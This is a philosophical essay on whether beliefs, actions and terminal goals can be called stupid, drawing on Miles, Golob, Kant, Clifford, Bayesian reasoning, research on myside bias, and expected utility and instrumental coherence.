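# Can Beliefs, Actions and Goals Be Stupid? The Standards of Rational Judgement and the Case of Terminal Goals

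## What it means to call a belief, an action or a goal stupid

To call something stupid is to say that it falls short of a standard, and the standard depends on the kind of thing being judged. Beliefs are usually judged against the evidence, and actions against what the agent was trying to achieve. Goals are harder to judge. People want many things because they serve some further purpose, and such a goal can serve its purpose badly. But people also want some things for their own sake, and since David Hume in the eighteenth century, philosophers have disputed whether these wants can be rationally criticised. The dispute belongs to the theory of practical rationality, which deals with what it makes sense to do, intend and want.

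Robert Miles, who makes videos about the safety of artificial intelligence, gives an example in his video "Intelligence and Stupidity". Someone looks out of the window, sees snow and a snowman, and concludes that it is a warm, sunny day. Miles calls the belief stupid because it is wrong and the person had all the clues needed to realise that. Going out without a coat is stupid for someone who wants to stay warm, but it may be sensible for someone who has overheated in a sauna and wants to cool down. To tell which of them acted stupidly, an observer has to know what each wanted, as well as what they did and what came of it.

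In ordinary talk nobody spells this out. Miles's explanation is that people mostly want similar things, so a speaker who calls an action stupid can trust the listener to infer the goal. Sometimes the listener infers the wrong one. In *L'avenir du crétinisme*, the philosopher Pascal Engel retells an anecdote from Daniel Dennett about a village idiot whom the townspeople mock because, whenever they offer him a nickel or a dime, he takes the nickel, which is worth half as much. When asked why, he asks whether they would keep offering if he took the dime. The townspeople had assumed he wanted the more valuable coin, but he wanted a steady supply of nickels, and his choice was a shrewd way to get it.

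### Terminal and instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it serves another of its goals. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Philosophers also call terminal goals final ends, ultimate ends or intrinsic desires. Miles imagines wanting to visit a distant town and therefore wanting to find a railway station. Wanting to find a pogo stick instead would be a stupid instrumental goal, because a pogo stick is a very poor way to travel that far. It might be a good idea for someone whose terminal goal was to have fun.

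Miles argues from these cases that beliefs can be stupid relative to evidence or to reality, actions relative to goals, and instrumental goals relative to terminal ones. He says terminal goals cannot be stupid, because there is nothing left to judge them against. One of his earlier examples was an imaginary, enormously capable machine that wants only to collect stamps, and he was answering viewers who had called that example stupid. He replied that collecting stamps looks stupid because it would be a poor means to the things humans want for their own sake, and the machine does not want those things.

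"Terminal" describes a goal's place in a particular agent's motivation, not its strength, nobility or duration. A passing wish to taste something sweet can be as terminal as a lifelong devotion to justice. The same thing can be a terminal goal for one person and an instrumental goal for another, and one person can want it in both ways at once. A railway enthusiast bound for the distant town wants to find the station because the train will take her there, and also because she loves stations. One way to distinguish these two motives is to ask how much she would still want to find the station if doing so served no other goal. If no trains are running, an ordinary traveller loses interest in the station, but the enthusiast may still go. The cancellation is a reason to stop wanting the station as a means of travel, but it is no criticism of her fondness for stations.

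### Stupid, mistaken, unintelligent, foolish

Miles applies "stupid" to almost any failure of belief or choice. Philosophers who have studied stupidity use the word more narrowly, and Sacha Golob, in *A New Theory of Stupidity* (2019), distinguishes it from several related concepts. A person can be mistaken without being stupid, as when someone in a hurry misreads the venue of a meeting in an email. To be unintelligent, or "dumb" in Golob's vocabulary, is to lack the processing power that IQ tests try to measure. Robert Sternberg, who edited a collection by psychologists called *Why Smart People Can Be So Stupid*, reported that most of his contributors instead understood stupidity as a failure to make the best use of one's abilities. Foolishness, as Golob uses the word, is bad prudential judgement, such as misplaced priorities or a poor sense of risk. His example is John Allen Paulos, who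 lost vast sums on the stock market in a run of increasingly ill-judged bets despite being a noted mathematician.

Immanuel Kant had already distinguished stupidity from low intelligence. In *The Analytic of Principles*, a part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he identifies stupidity with a lack of judgement, the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. A physician, a judge or a ruler may know many excellent rules well enough to teach them and still apply them badly. Further instruction cannot correct this, because a rule for applying rules would itself have to be applied, which requires the judgement the learner lacks. Kant concludes that judgement is a talent that can be practised but not taught. He allows that some errors come from too little practice with examples, which sharpen judgement, but he sees no remedy for lacking the talent itself.

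This account does not depend on a goal. The physician fails by misclassifying the patient's illness, whatever the physician hoped to gain from the diagnosis. Kant's standard is therefore closer to the one Miles applies to beliefs than to the one he applies to actions.

The Austrian novelist Robert Musil lectured on stupidity in Vienna in 1937, and Guerreiro's *Our Beloved Stupidity* describes the lecture as a vital reference for later writers. Musil, whom Golob quotes, distinguished plain dullness of comprehension from a "higher, pretentious form of stupidity", which is less a lack of intelligence than a failure of it and can even be a sign of intelligence. He thought this higher form was more dangerous and called it a disease of culture.

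Engel (2016), in *The Epistemology of Stupidity*, draws a similar distinction. He treats stupidity proper as a defect in a person's competence and way of judging, and foolishness as a failure to appreciate what inquiry is for, a kind of indifference to truth and knowledge. His French essay cites the seventeenth-century philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, who compared the dull mind with the *bel esprit*, the wit who wants only to shine. Malebranche wrote that both are closed to the truth, but that the dull mind respects it while the wit despises it.

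Engel concedes that the border between stupidity and foolishness is less sharp than his classification suggests, but his foolish person still presents a difficulty for Miles's scheme. If the wit wants to shine and succeeds, he need not be choosing bad means. Engel objects to what the wit cares about, and this objection works only if truth deserves respect even from people who have no interest in it. As Engel reads them, the classical moralists accepted that premise because they took both truth and its value to be objective. Miles would have to say that a wit who wants to shine for its own sake has unusual terminal goals but no intellectual fault.

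### Golob's definition

Golob defines stupidity as a relation between an agent (a person or a group), a goal and a concept. An agent is stupid with respect to a goal G and a concept C if and only if two conditions hold:

- (i) by using C in pursuit of G, the agent hampers that very pursuit;
- (ii) the agent uses C because the agent's stock of concepts holds no better one that could do the same explanatory work, or holds one to which the agent has only limited mental access.

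Golob's main example is Douglas Haig, who commanded the British forces on the Western Front from December 1915 to the end of the First World War. Sir Ian Hamilton, another British general, supposedly remarked that Haig saw the Western Front as "mobile operations at the halt". Haig had trained for cavalry warfare and, if the remark is accurate, went on interpreting the trenches in those terms, as a mobile campaign that had temporarily stopped. Golob does not vouch for the history. He claims only that if Haig did think this way, his conduct was stupid.

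Condition (i) concerns the effect. Haig was intensely committed to commanding successfully, and the cavalry concepts got in the way. By itself, this condition would be too broad, because people undermine their own goals in many ways, such as giving in to temptation against their better judgement, which philosophers call weakness of will.

Condition (ii) narrows the range of cases by specifying the cause. Suppose that Haig understood trench warfare but kept to the old ideas because they left him more free time. Golob would then call him negligent, and an energetic successor would solve the problem. If Haig instead worked as hard as he could within a framework that his whole training had instilled, a successor with the same training would do no better, however energetic or intelligent. Sternberg judged the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain foolish, not stupid, for appeasing Hitler.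 Golob answers that this too depends on the cause. The policy would be foolish if it came from vanity or pressure from his party, but stupid if Chamberlain failed to grasp what fascism was and so took Hitler for an ordinary right-wing nationalist.

The second half of condition (ii) covers people who have the right concept but cannot use it easily. Golob supposes, for the sake of argument, that the best way to reduce the harm done by drug addiction is to hold addicts responsible without blaming them. A politician who sincerely wants to reduce the harm but has no concept of responsibility separate from blame is plainly stupid in relation to that goal. A second politician, who has come across the idea but can bring it to mind only with effort, is stupid to some degree. A third could explain it fluently, but always thinks of addiction in terms of shame because of her religious convictions. She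 only behaves as if she were stupid, since she lacks none of the concepts she needs.

Using the same concept can be stupid for one goal and not for another. In another of Golob's cases, village elders can explain illness only by talk of witches. Their use of the concept is stupid if they want less sickness in the village, because there are no witches and hunting them cures nobody, but it serves them very well if they want to deflect questions about their own leadership. People can therefore avoid being stupid, by this definition, by aiming for less. If two physicists work in a new field with the same inadequate concepts, the one who hopes to grasp the fundamental nature of the phenomenon is stupid, while the one who hopes to make a little progress for others to build on is not. Golob accepts this result, though it may seem unfair to the more ambitious physicist, and points out that people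 can admire someone as brave and still think the person stupid.

Golob's definition does not require assessing the goal itself. He raises the possibility of "a stupidity of ends, not means" but sets it aside because establishing any rational standard for ends has proved extremely difficult. He also takes no position on whether some goals are so basic that every agent must have them, though he suspects that people usually assume so when they call someone stupid without qualification. His theory therefore fits Miles's claim about actions but leaves the claim about terminal goals undecided. Someone who thinks that terminal goals can be stupid could adopt Golob's definition for means and add a separate account of ends.

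### Irrational or arational

An irrational belief violates the standards of reason, whereas digestion and the weather are "arational", meaning that those standards do not apply to them. Philosophers disagree about whether the standards apply to desires and emotions.

"Terminal goals cannot be stupid" could mean that every terminal goal is rational, or that no standard of rationality applies to terminal goals. Miles's reason, that nothing remains to judge such goals against, supports only the second claim. If that claim is right, terminal goals cannot be praised as rational or criticised as irrational. Wanting one's children to flourish, when one wants it for its own sake, is then neither more nor less rational than wanting stamps.

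### Coherence and reasons

Even where the standards of reason apply, "rational" can mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes what would make a person's attitudes and actions cohere from what the person has reason to do. Beliefs, intentions and preferences can cohere, or fit together, whether or not any of them is correct. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief, an action or a goal. The entry defines instrumental rationality as taking suitable means to one's ends, and "suitable" can be understood in terms of either coherence or reasons. Many who write on the subject accept the distinction, though some philosophers question it. The entry offers three cases in which what would be coherent differs from what the person has reason to do.

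A smoker who wants health more than anything else may still intend, out of habit, to have a cigarette. He knows he must light it to smoke it. If he then intends to light it, he is locally coherent, meaning coherent within that small group of attitudes, because the intention fits his plan to smoke. But he is incoherent when all his desires are considered, and on the view that people have reason to do what would best satisfy their strongest desires, he ought not to light it.

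A woman who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Her decision to mix it with tonic and drink it is consistent with what she wants and believes. But if her reasons depend on what is actually in the bottle, she has no reason to drink it.

The last case concerns a terminal goal. A madman wants above all to set off a nuclear war, and he knows that pressing a certain button would start one. His intention to press it coheres with everything else in his mind. On a desire-based theory, reasons come from what the agent wants, so he ought to press the button. He presumably ought not to press it on a value-based theory, since the ends worth pursuing then depend on what is valuable independently of anyone's desires.

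The two questions can sometimes have the same answer. Some philosophers hold that people ought to be coherent in the same way that they ought to care for their children, which would make coherence something people have reason to seek. That would still not settle the madman's case, since he is already coherent. The example rules out any conflict between his goal and his other desires or beliefs, so a critic who calls the goal stupid has to hold that a nuclear war is not worth wanting, regardless of what he wants.

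## How beliefs are judged: evidence and reality

Miles called the belief about the snow stupid because it was wrong and because it went against the clues. These two faults usually go together, since people who follow their evidence are usually right. But a belief can be true without any evidence for it, or false despite good evidence.

### Truth and support

Take four people who each form an opinion about the weather.

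- Ruth looks out of the window, sees snow and a snowman, and concludes that it is cold. She is right.
- Tom has not opened his curtains. He tosses a coin, having decided that heads will mean cold, gets heads and is convinced. It happens to be cold.
- Nina sees exactly what Ruth sees and draws the same conclusion, but a film crew has covered her street with artificial snow overnight. The day is warm.
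- Carl, the person in Miles's example, sees real snow and concludes that it is warm and sunny.

Carl's belief is stupid by any standard, and Ruth's is not. Nina's belief is false but not stupid, because her street looked the same from the window as Ruth's did. If she had noticed cameras and lighting rigs, her evidence would have been different and the same conclusion might have been stupid. Tom is harder to judge, since people tend to forgive a belief that turns out to be true. But he reached his in a stupid way, because the coin was just as likely to land heads on a warm day, and he would have been equally convinced.

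If beliefs were judged by whether they were true, Tom would pass, Nina would fail, and "stupid" would often just mean "unlucky". The criticism of Carl therefore rests on Miles's second ground. Carl's bad reasoning is easy to notice because his belief is false, but it would have been just as bad if the snow had been artificial and the day warm. Philosophers use the term "epistemic rationality" for believing what one's evidence supports, and Ruth and Nina are equally rational in this sense.

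### Bayes' theorem

Evidence can support a belief strongly or weakly, so many philosophers replace plain belief with credence, a degree of belief given as a number from 0 to 1. The credence someone holds before taking a piece of evidence into account is the prior. Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, relates the prior to the credence the person should hold afterwards. If the day must be either cold or warm, the theorem reads:

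P(cold | snow) = P(snow | cold) × P(cold) ÷ [P(snow | cold) × P(cold) + P(snow | warm) × P(warm)]

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that Ruth's prior for cold is 0.5, and that the probability of seeing snow from her window is 0.6 on a cold day and 0.001 on a warm one. The top line is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The bottom line adds 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 to that, which makes 0.3005. Dividing gives about 0.998, the probability that it is cold given that she sees snow. Equivalently, over 2,000 mornings, half of them cold, Ruth would see snow on 600 of the cold mornings and one of the warm ones, so 600 of the 601 snowy mornings would be cold.

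The theorem follows mathematically from the definition of conditional probability. It becomes a standard for judging believers only with the further claim that people who learn something should adopt the resulting number as their new credence. By that standard Nina should also be 0.998 confident, even though hers is the one morning in 601 that is warm, because that credence already allows for such a morning.

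How strongly the snow supports a belief also depends on what else the person knows. If Nina knew that film crews often worked in her street, she might put the probability of seeing snow on a warm day at 0.2, and the calculation would give 0.75. Even Carl could satisfy the theorem while remaining 90 per cent confident that it was warm after seeing the snow, but only if his prior credence in cold had been about 0.0002. Bayes' theorem does not settle where priors should come from, so on its own it shows that Carl reasoned badly only if he began with a less extreme prior.

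### Measuring a credence against reality

Bayes' theorem can be used to check a credence against the evidence, while the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, compares it with what happened. For a yes-or-no question, the score is usually the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if false. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. If Tom's coin made him 0.9 confident that it was cold and Carl was 0.1 confident that it was cold, the four people score as follows.

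| Person | Credence that it is cold | Actual weather | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.9983 | cold | 0.000003 |
| Tom | 0.9 | cold | 0.01 |
| Nina | 0.9983 | warm | 0.997 |
| Carl | 0.1 | cold | 0.81 |

Nina scores worse than Carl, and Tom scores better than he would have by admitting ignorance, since a credence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. A single score therefore cannot show who reasoned well.

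Over many cases luck matters less. Someone who responded to all 601 snowy mornings as Ruth and Nina did would average about 0.002, including the disastrous morning with the film crew. Carl's response would average about 0.81. If Tom went on tossing coins and trusting them to the same degree, he would average 0.41. This is because, if the probability of cold is p and a person's credence is c, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The person can't control the second term, and the first is smallest when c equals p. People who want to be accurate therefore do best to match their credences to the probabilities, which they estimate from evidence. So the standards of evidence and accuracy agree in the long run, provided that the evidence is not systematically misleading.

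### Clifford's shipowner

Tom's guess harms nobody, but an unsupported belief can kill people, as in a case from *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) by the English mathematician William Clifford. A shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in a ship he knows is old, not very well built and often in need of repair. People have suggested to him that it may not be seaworthy. He considers an expensive overhaul, then talks himself out of his doubts by reasoning that the ship has survived many voyages, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. He sincerely believes the ship is safe by the time it sails, but it sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance.

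Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths, and says that his sincerity is no defence because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". The owner would be just as guilty, though not found out, if the ship had arrived safely on that voyage and many later ones. For Clifford, his guilt depends on how he came by the belief, not on whether it was true. In another example, agitators publicly accuse members of a religious group of stealing children, on evidence that a fair inquiry would have overturned. Clifford says they would be no less to blame if a still better inquiry later proved the charges true.

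Clifford considers the objection that the owner's fault lies in what he did rather than in what he believed, since he could have been certain that the ship was sound and still had it inspected. Clifford agrees that people have a duty to investigate even when they are certain, but denies that belief and action can be fully separated. Someone who already holds a belief, or wants to hold it, cannot investigate the question as fairly as someone in real doubt. Beliefs that lead to no immediate action still shape later beliefs and eventually conduct.

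Clifford concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He says that someone who has no time to study a question should have no time to hold a belief about it. But he allows people to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, partly because they can get more evidence by acting and watching the results.

The shipowner example does not show that unsupported belief is always wrong, since many unsupported beliefs seem harmless. Clifford answers by comparing careless belief to theft. Even if the transfer of property does no harm, stealing makes the thief dishonest, and careless belief likewise makes the believer credulous and encourages others to deceive him. The argument is plausible for habits of careless belief, but it is much less plausible that one careless belief about a trivial matter wrongs mankind. Matthew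 Arnold criticised the essay, and the philosopher William James responded to it twenty years later, as Daniel Bivona recounts in *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*. James argued that people may let their feelings decide questions that evidence cannot settle and that cannot be put off.

The owner's belief can be criticised on intellectual grounds without Clifford's moral rule, because it ignored what he knew about the ship. That would be true even if the ship had carried only cargo. The criticism also does not depend on the belief having served him badly. It spared him the cost of an overhaul and gave him an easy conscience, and he was insured against the loss. If he cared about little else, the belief was useful to him even though it was badly supported. Whether evidence should matter to someone who does not want the truth is a further question.

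### Evidence or reliability

"Evidentialism" (1985), by the American philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, states the evidential standard without Clifford's moral claims. They held that believing something, disbelieving it or suspending judgement is justified for a person at a given time if and only if that attitude fits the evidence the person has at that time. By this standard Nina's belief is justified, and so is that of a lazier shipowner who has heard only good reports of his ship and never inspected it. He may be to blame for not inquiring, but his belief fits the evidence he has. Conee and Feldman also distinguished having good evidence from using it. If Tom opened his curtains and saw snow, but the coin remained his only reason for believing it was cold, his belief would be justified but not what they called well-founded.

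Other philosophers think this leaves out the point of having evidence, which is to get things right. In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, called reliabilism, a belief about the weather is justified if it comes from looking out of the window but not if it comes from tossing a coin, because only looking usually gives the right answer.

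Reliabilism can explain how a belief stays justified after the evidence for it is forgotten. In a later example of Goldman's, Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of a respectable newspaper. She still believes what she read but has long forgotten where she read it. Goldman thinks her belief is justified, but that it would not be if she had got it from a disreputable tabloid. Yet her present evidence, that she seems to remember that broccoli is healthy, could be the same in both cases. An evidentialist can reply that seeming to remember something is itself evidence, and that Sally would be reasonable in either case, though less well connected to the truth if she had relied on the tabloid.

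The reliabilist also has to say which process produced a belief. The process behind Nina's belief can be described as looking out of a window, which is generally reliable, or as looking out onto a street dressed as a film set, which is not. Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists had no principled way to choose between such descriptions, a difficulty now known as the generality problem.

A thought experiment that goes back to René Descartes provides a sharper test. Suppose a powerful demon gives someone exactly the experiences of an ordinary person, but almost everything they seem to show is false. The victim sees snow, feels a draught from the window and concludes that it is cold, but there is no window and no weather. In 1983, Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used such a case against reliabilism, which implies that none of these beliefs are justified because the victim's ways of forming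 them are unreliable. Yet the victim has the same evidence as an ordinary person and reasons from it equally well, so it is hard to see why the victim should count as less reasonable.

Goldman later replied by distinguishing two kinds of justification. The victim's beliefs lack the strong kind, which requires a reliable process, but have a weak kind, because the victim is blameless and cannot discover the deception. Some philosophers say instead that the victim is excused but not justified. Either reply may be right about what justification or knowledge requires without implying that the victim is stupid. Calling someone stupid criticises how they used the evidence they had, and the victim used it as well as anyone could.

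Laurence BonJour's 1980 example supports the same conclusion from the opposite direction. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant but does not know it. One day he comes to believe that the president is in New York, though he has no evidence for this or for his clairvoyance. The belief is true, and a reliable process produced it. From his own perspective, however, Norman is in much the same position as Tom, and most people think he ought to distrust a conviction that has no apparent source.

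Reality still determines whether a belief is true and whether following the evidence works. The case of the demon's victim shows that a belief can be false, and following the evidence can fail, through no fault of the believer.

### Whether intelligence protects against badly supported beliefs

Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own side, is a common fault in handling evidence. The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak have argued that more intelligent people are not much less prone to it. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told a group of Americans that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. Another group read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, had the same record and that Germany was considering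 a ban. The figure was real for the Explorer.

In the first group, 78.4 per cent favoured a ban, compared with 51.4 per cent in the second. When asked whether the car should be allowed on the streets like any other, 73.7 per cent of the first group said no to the German car in America, and 39.2 per cent of the second said no to the American car in Germany. Participants above the median in intelligence were as biased as those below it. Intelligence did help in logic puzzles when the instructions told people to set aside what they believed about the subject. Participants in the car experiment got no such instruction, and people rarely get one in ordinary life.

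The experiment is an imperfect test of belief because participants judged what governments should do, and someone who cares more about American lives or jobs than German ones could answer differently in the two cases without misjudging any evidence. FORRT, which catalogues replications, also lists one attempt to repeat the work in *On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability*, the 2008 paper that reported the car experiment. It marks that attempt, published in 2015, as failed, but does not specify which of the paper's experiments the attempt covered.

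Later studies tested more directly what people took the evidence to show. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave Americans a table of results from an imaginary study of gun control and asked whether crime had gone up or down. Such tables are easy to misread. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) describe a difficult version in which the first row has 25 cases of one outcome and 7 of the other, and the second row has 32 and 18. The second row has more cases of the first outcome, but that outcome is more common in the first row, at 78 per cent against 64. Kahan's team reported that skill with numbers helped people read the table only when the answer suited their politics, which would mean that this skill makes political bias worse.

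Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated this test with 2,355 people from a representative American panel, about twice as many as in the original. They assigned each participant one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. Participants stated their position, took a nine-item test of numerical ability and then read a table like Kahan's, with the correct answer varied at random. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their political identity. Participants with better numerical ability answered correctly more often overall, and by practically the same amount whether or not the answer suited their political identity. On gun control, the original topic, the bias was smaller among the more numerate, but the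 difference was not statistically significant.

Stagnaro and colleagues contradict Kahan's claim that ability increases the bias. They also found that ability did not reduce it, which gives Stanovich's claim some indirect support, though numerical skill is only one part of intelligence. The difficulty of the task also seems to affect the bias. Gustafsson and colleagues ran experiments using a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but supplying the percentages reduced it substantially. People may rely on what they already believe when working out the answer takes effort.

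The two sides can differ without either failing to respect the evidence. Suppose one person gives a credence of 0.9 to the claim that a policy works and another gives it 0.1. Both then read a study whose result is four times as likely if the policy works as if it does not. By Bayes' theorem, they should move to about 0.97 and 0.31. They still disagree, but neither has made a mistake. In a conference poster, *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*, Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson (2025) report that open-minded and intellectually humble people showed more myside bias, and suggest that it can come from careful earlier thought. This defence fits the table experiments less well. Participants had to say what the table showed, not whether the policy worked, and Stagnaro and colleagues still found a gap of about 8 points after allowing for prior beliefs.

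Experiments that separate bias from accuracy point to a similar gap between the two. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 274 Americans to judge political headlines, and 222 people in Britain and the United States to judge claims about COVID-19 vaccines. They measured how well each participant told true claims from false ones. They also measured myside bias, which is how much more readily a participant accepted claims that suited their views than claims that didn't. Participants who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an answer that comes to mind easily, tended to be better at telling true from false (correlations of 0.30 and 0.32), but their scores had no reliable connection with myside bias (0.11 and −0.12). *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* (Stolp, Finn and colleagues, 2026) reports a German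 survey of 1,359 people in which bias was unrelated to education and slightly greater among those who knew more about politics. Neither team measured intelligence itself.

Some evidence suggests that intelligence helps once an error has been pointed out. In *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024) describe two experiments, with 355 and 725 participants, on news reports that were later corrected. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was associated with attitude change after the correction, but enjoyment of thinking was not. This would fit the logic puzzle results, in which ability made a difference after the instructions had told people what to guard against.

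## How actions are judged: the agent's goals and beliefs

Carl's belief about the weather was stupid whatever he wanted, but whether it would be stupid for him to go out without a coat also depends on his goals. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, an agent's beliefs and goals together determine which action is best for it.

### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents how strongly the agent prefers them. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence that it will come about:

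EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here a is an action, s is a possible state of the world, P(s) is the agent's credence in that state, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a when s holds. The sign Σ means to add up the products for all the states. This simple version assumes the action doesn't affect which state holds, just as wearing a coat doesn't affect the weather. According to the theory, an agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility.

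Suppose Anna wants to stay warm, while Ben has just come out of a sauna and wants to cool down. Both have a credence of 0.95 that it is cold outside and 0.05 that it is warm.

| Person and action | Utility if cold | Utility if warm | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, with a coat | 10 | −2 | 9.4 |
| Anna, without a coat | −20 | 5 | −18.75 |
| Ben, with a coat | −5 | −10 | −5.25 |
| Ben, without a coat | 10 | −1 | 9.45 |

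Anna scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−2) = 9.4 with the coat and 0.95 × (−20) + 0.05 × 5 = −18.75 without it. Ben scores −4.75 − 0.5 = −5.25 with the coat and 9.5 − 0.05 = 9.45 without it. So Anna should wear a coat and Ben should not, even though they agree about the weather.

Anna's utilities are useful only for comparing her own options, since doubling them all, or adding 100 to each, wouldn't change her best choice. So Ben's 9.45 doesn't mean he will enjoy his walk slightly more than Anna enjoys hers.

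Beliefs matter more to Anna's choice than to Ben's. If Anna thinks the probability of cold weather is p, the coat scores 12p − 2 and going without scores 5 − 25p, so the coat is better whenever p is above 7/37, or about 0.19. This threshold is low because freezing would be much worse for her than overheating, so wearing the coat can be the better choice even if she thinks the day will probably be warm. Ben is better off without a coat in either weather, so no belief about the temperature would make it sensible for him to wear one.

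This calculation does not assess the utilities themselves. Decision theorists require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another in certain ways, but Miles's stamp-collecting machine could meet those requirements and use the same formula, assigning high utilities to outcomes with many stamps.

The possible states can include what the agent will do later. In an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He ought to write the review, which requires accepting the invitation, but if he accepts he will very probably never write it. Suppose a finished review is worth 10, an accepted but unwritten one −10, and a refusal 0. If he has a 10 per cent chance of finishing, accepting has an expected value of −8, so he should decline. For Professor Dispatch, who has a 90 per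 cent chance of finishing, accepting has an expected value of 8.

Benjamin Kiesewetter has objected to this kind of verdict because Procrastinate cannot do everything he ought to do if he ought to accept and write the review and also ought to decline. The objection is a reason to doubt that people may treat their own laziness as just another fact to plan around. But an editor who knew Procrastinate well would probably hope that he declined.

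### Facts, evidence or beliefs

The formula uses the agent's own credences, which may be badly supported. Carl saw the snow but was still only 0.1 confident that it was cold. If he has the same utilities as Anna, the coat scores −0.8 for him and going without scores 2.5. Given his beliefs, he should leave the coat at home, but his evidence and the facts both favour wearing it. A film crew had covered Nina's street with artificial snow. If she also has Anna's utilities, her beliefs and her evidence both favour the coat, but the day is warm and she would be more comfortable without it.

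The woman who mistakes petrol for gin, a case that goes back to the philosopher Bernard Williams, acts sensibly by her own beliefs but not by the facts. Whether her evidence supports her belief depends on details that the story leaves open. It does if a prankster has refilled a gin bottle with petrol and she has too heavy a cold to smell anything, but not if she is pouring from a fuel can in a kitchen that reeks of petrol.

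The judgement can also depend on whose evidence is used. Suppose a friend saw the prankster refill the bottle and tells her not to drink from it. The friend is right, but is using evidence that she lacks. Good advice draws on everything the adviser knows, so she can need it without having been stupid.

A case Jackson described in 1991 counts against the view, held by some philosophers, that what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, whether or not the person could know them. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with any of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If she ought to do what is best given all the facts, she ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. Drug A is then the only drug she can be certain she ought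 not to prescribe, yet it is plainly the one to choose. A defender of the view can reply that prescribing A is reasonable but is not what she ought to do. That may be a coherent use of "ought", but it doesn't help her decide.

So the facts affect whether an action was stupid only through the evidence the agent had. Carl's case is harder, because his action fits his beliefs but not his evidence. People would probably call the action stupid, but he chose sensibly given what he believed, and his mistake was believing it. His neighbour Dora correctly believes that it is freezing, wants above all to stay warm, and has a coat within reach, but goes out without it. Nothing is wrong with her belief, so the fault must lie in how she got from her belief and goal to her action.

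### Instrumental coherence

Philosophers often study this kind of fault without using numbers. They look at intentions, which commit a person to acting in a way that mere desires do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is considerable agreement that people violate some requirement when they are instrumentally incoherent. A person is instrumentally incoherent if, at a single time, the person:

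- intends to achieve an end E;
- believes that they will achieve E only if they intend, at that time, to take a means M; and
- does not intend to take M.

The condition about belief is this precise because looser versions would count sensible people as incoherent. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and knows that a flight would get her there need not intend to fly, since she may prefer to go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth must intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain, even if she knows it is unavoidable, because it will happen whether or not she intends it. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork for her degree, provided she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes.

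*Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (Broome 2005) gives a similar formula. In its example, the Queen intends to catch a 10 a.m. plane and believes she will catch it only if she is awake at six. She need not intend to be awake at six if she is already getting up at five to feed the corgis.

An agent can be incoherent in this way without being ignorant of the means. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a certain car. She accepts that she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she doesn't intend to ever make one. She is incoherent whether or not the car is worth buying.

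The fault is more serious for a man standing on the windowsill of a burning hotel. Suppose he intends to survive, and knows that the firefighters' net below will hold him and that jumping now is his only way out, but is too frightened to form the intention to jump. More evidence would not help him, because he already believes everything he needs to.

R. Jay Wallace has argued that such people do have a fault in their beliefs. On his account, the man believes that he can survive, that he can survive only if he intends to jump, and that he does not intend to jump. These beliefs can't all be true. If Wallace is right, instrumental incoherence is a kind of inconsistency in belief, and the standards for belief explain what is wrong with it.

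Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, argues against this. One of his objections is that an outcome can be possible for someone even if it won't happen given her present intentions. A student who does not intend to study can still pass the test, in the sense that she is free to study. Likewise, the man on the windowsill can correctly believe both that he could survive and that he will die unless he changes his mind. Brunero also describes Alice, who intends to pass a test and knows that she must study, but forgets to form any intention to study and doesn't notice. She doesn't believe that she lacks the intention, so her beliefs are consistent, but she is still incoherent. And if the only fault were inconsistent belief, someone could correct it by falsely coming to believe that he intended the means, but believing that he was about to jump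 would not save the man on the windowsill.

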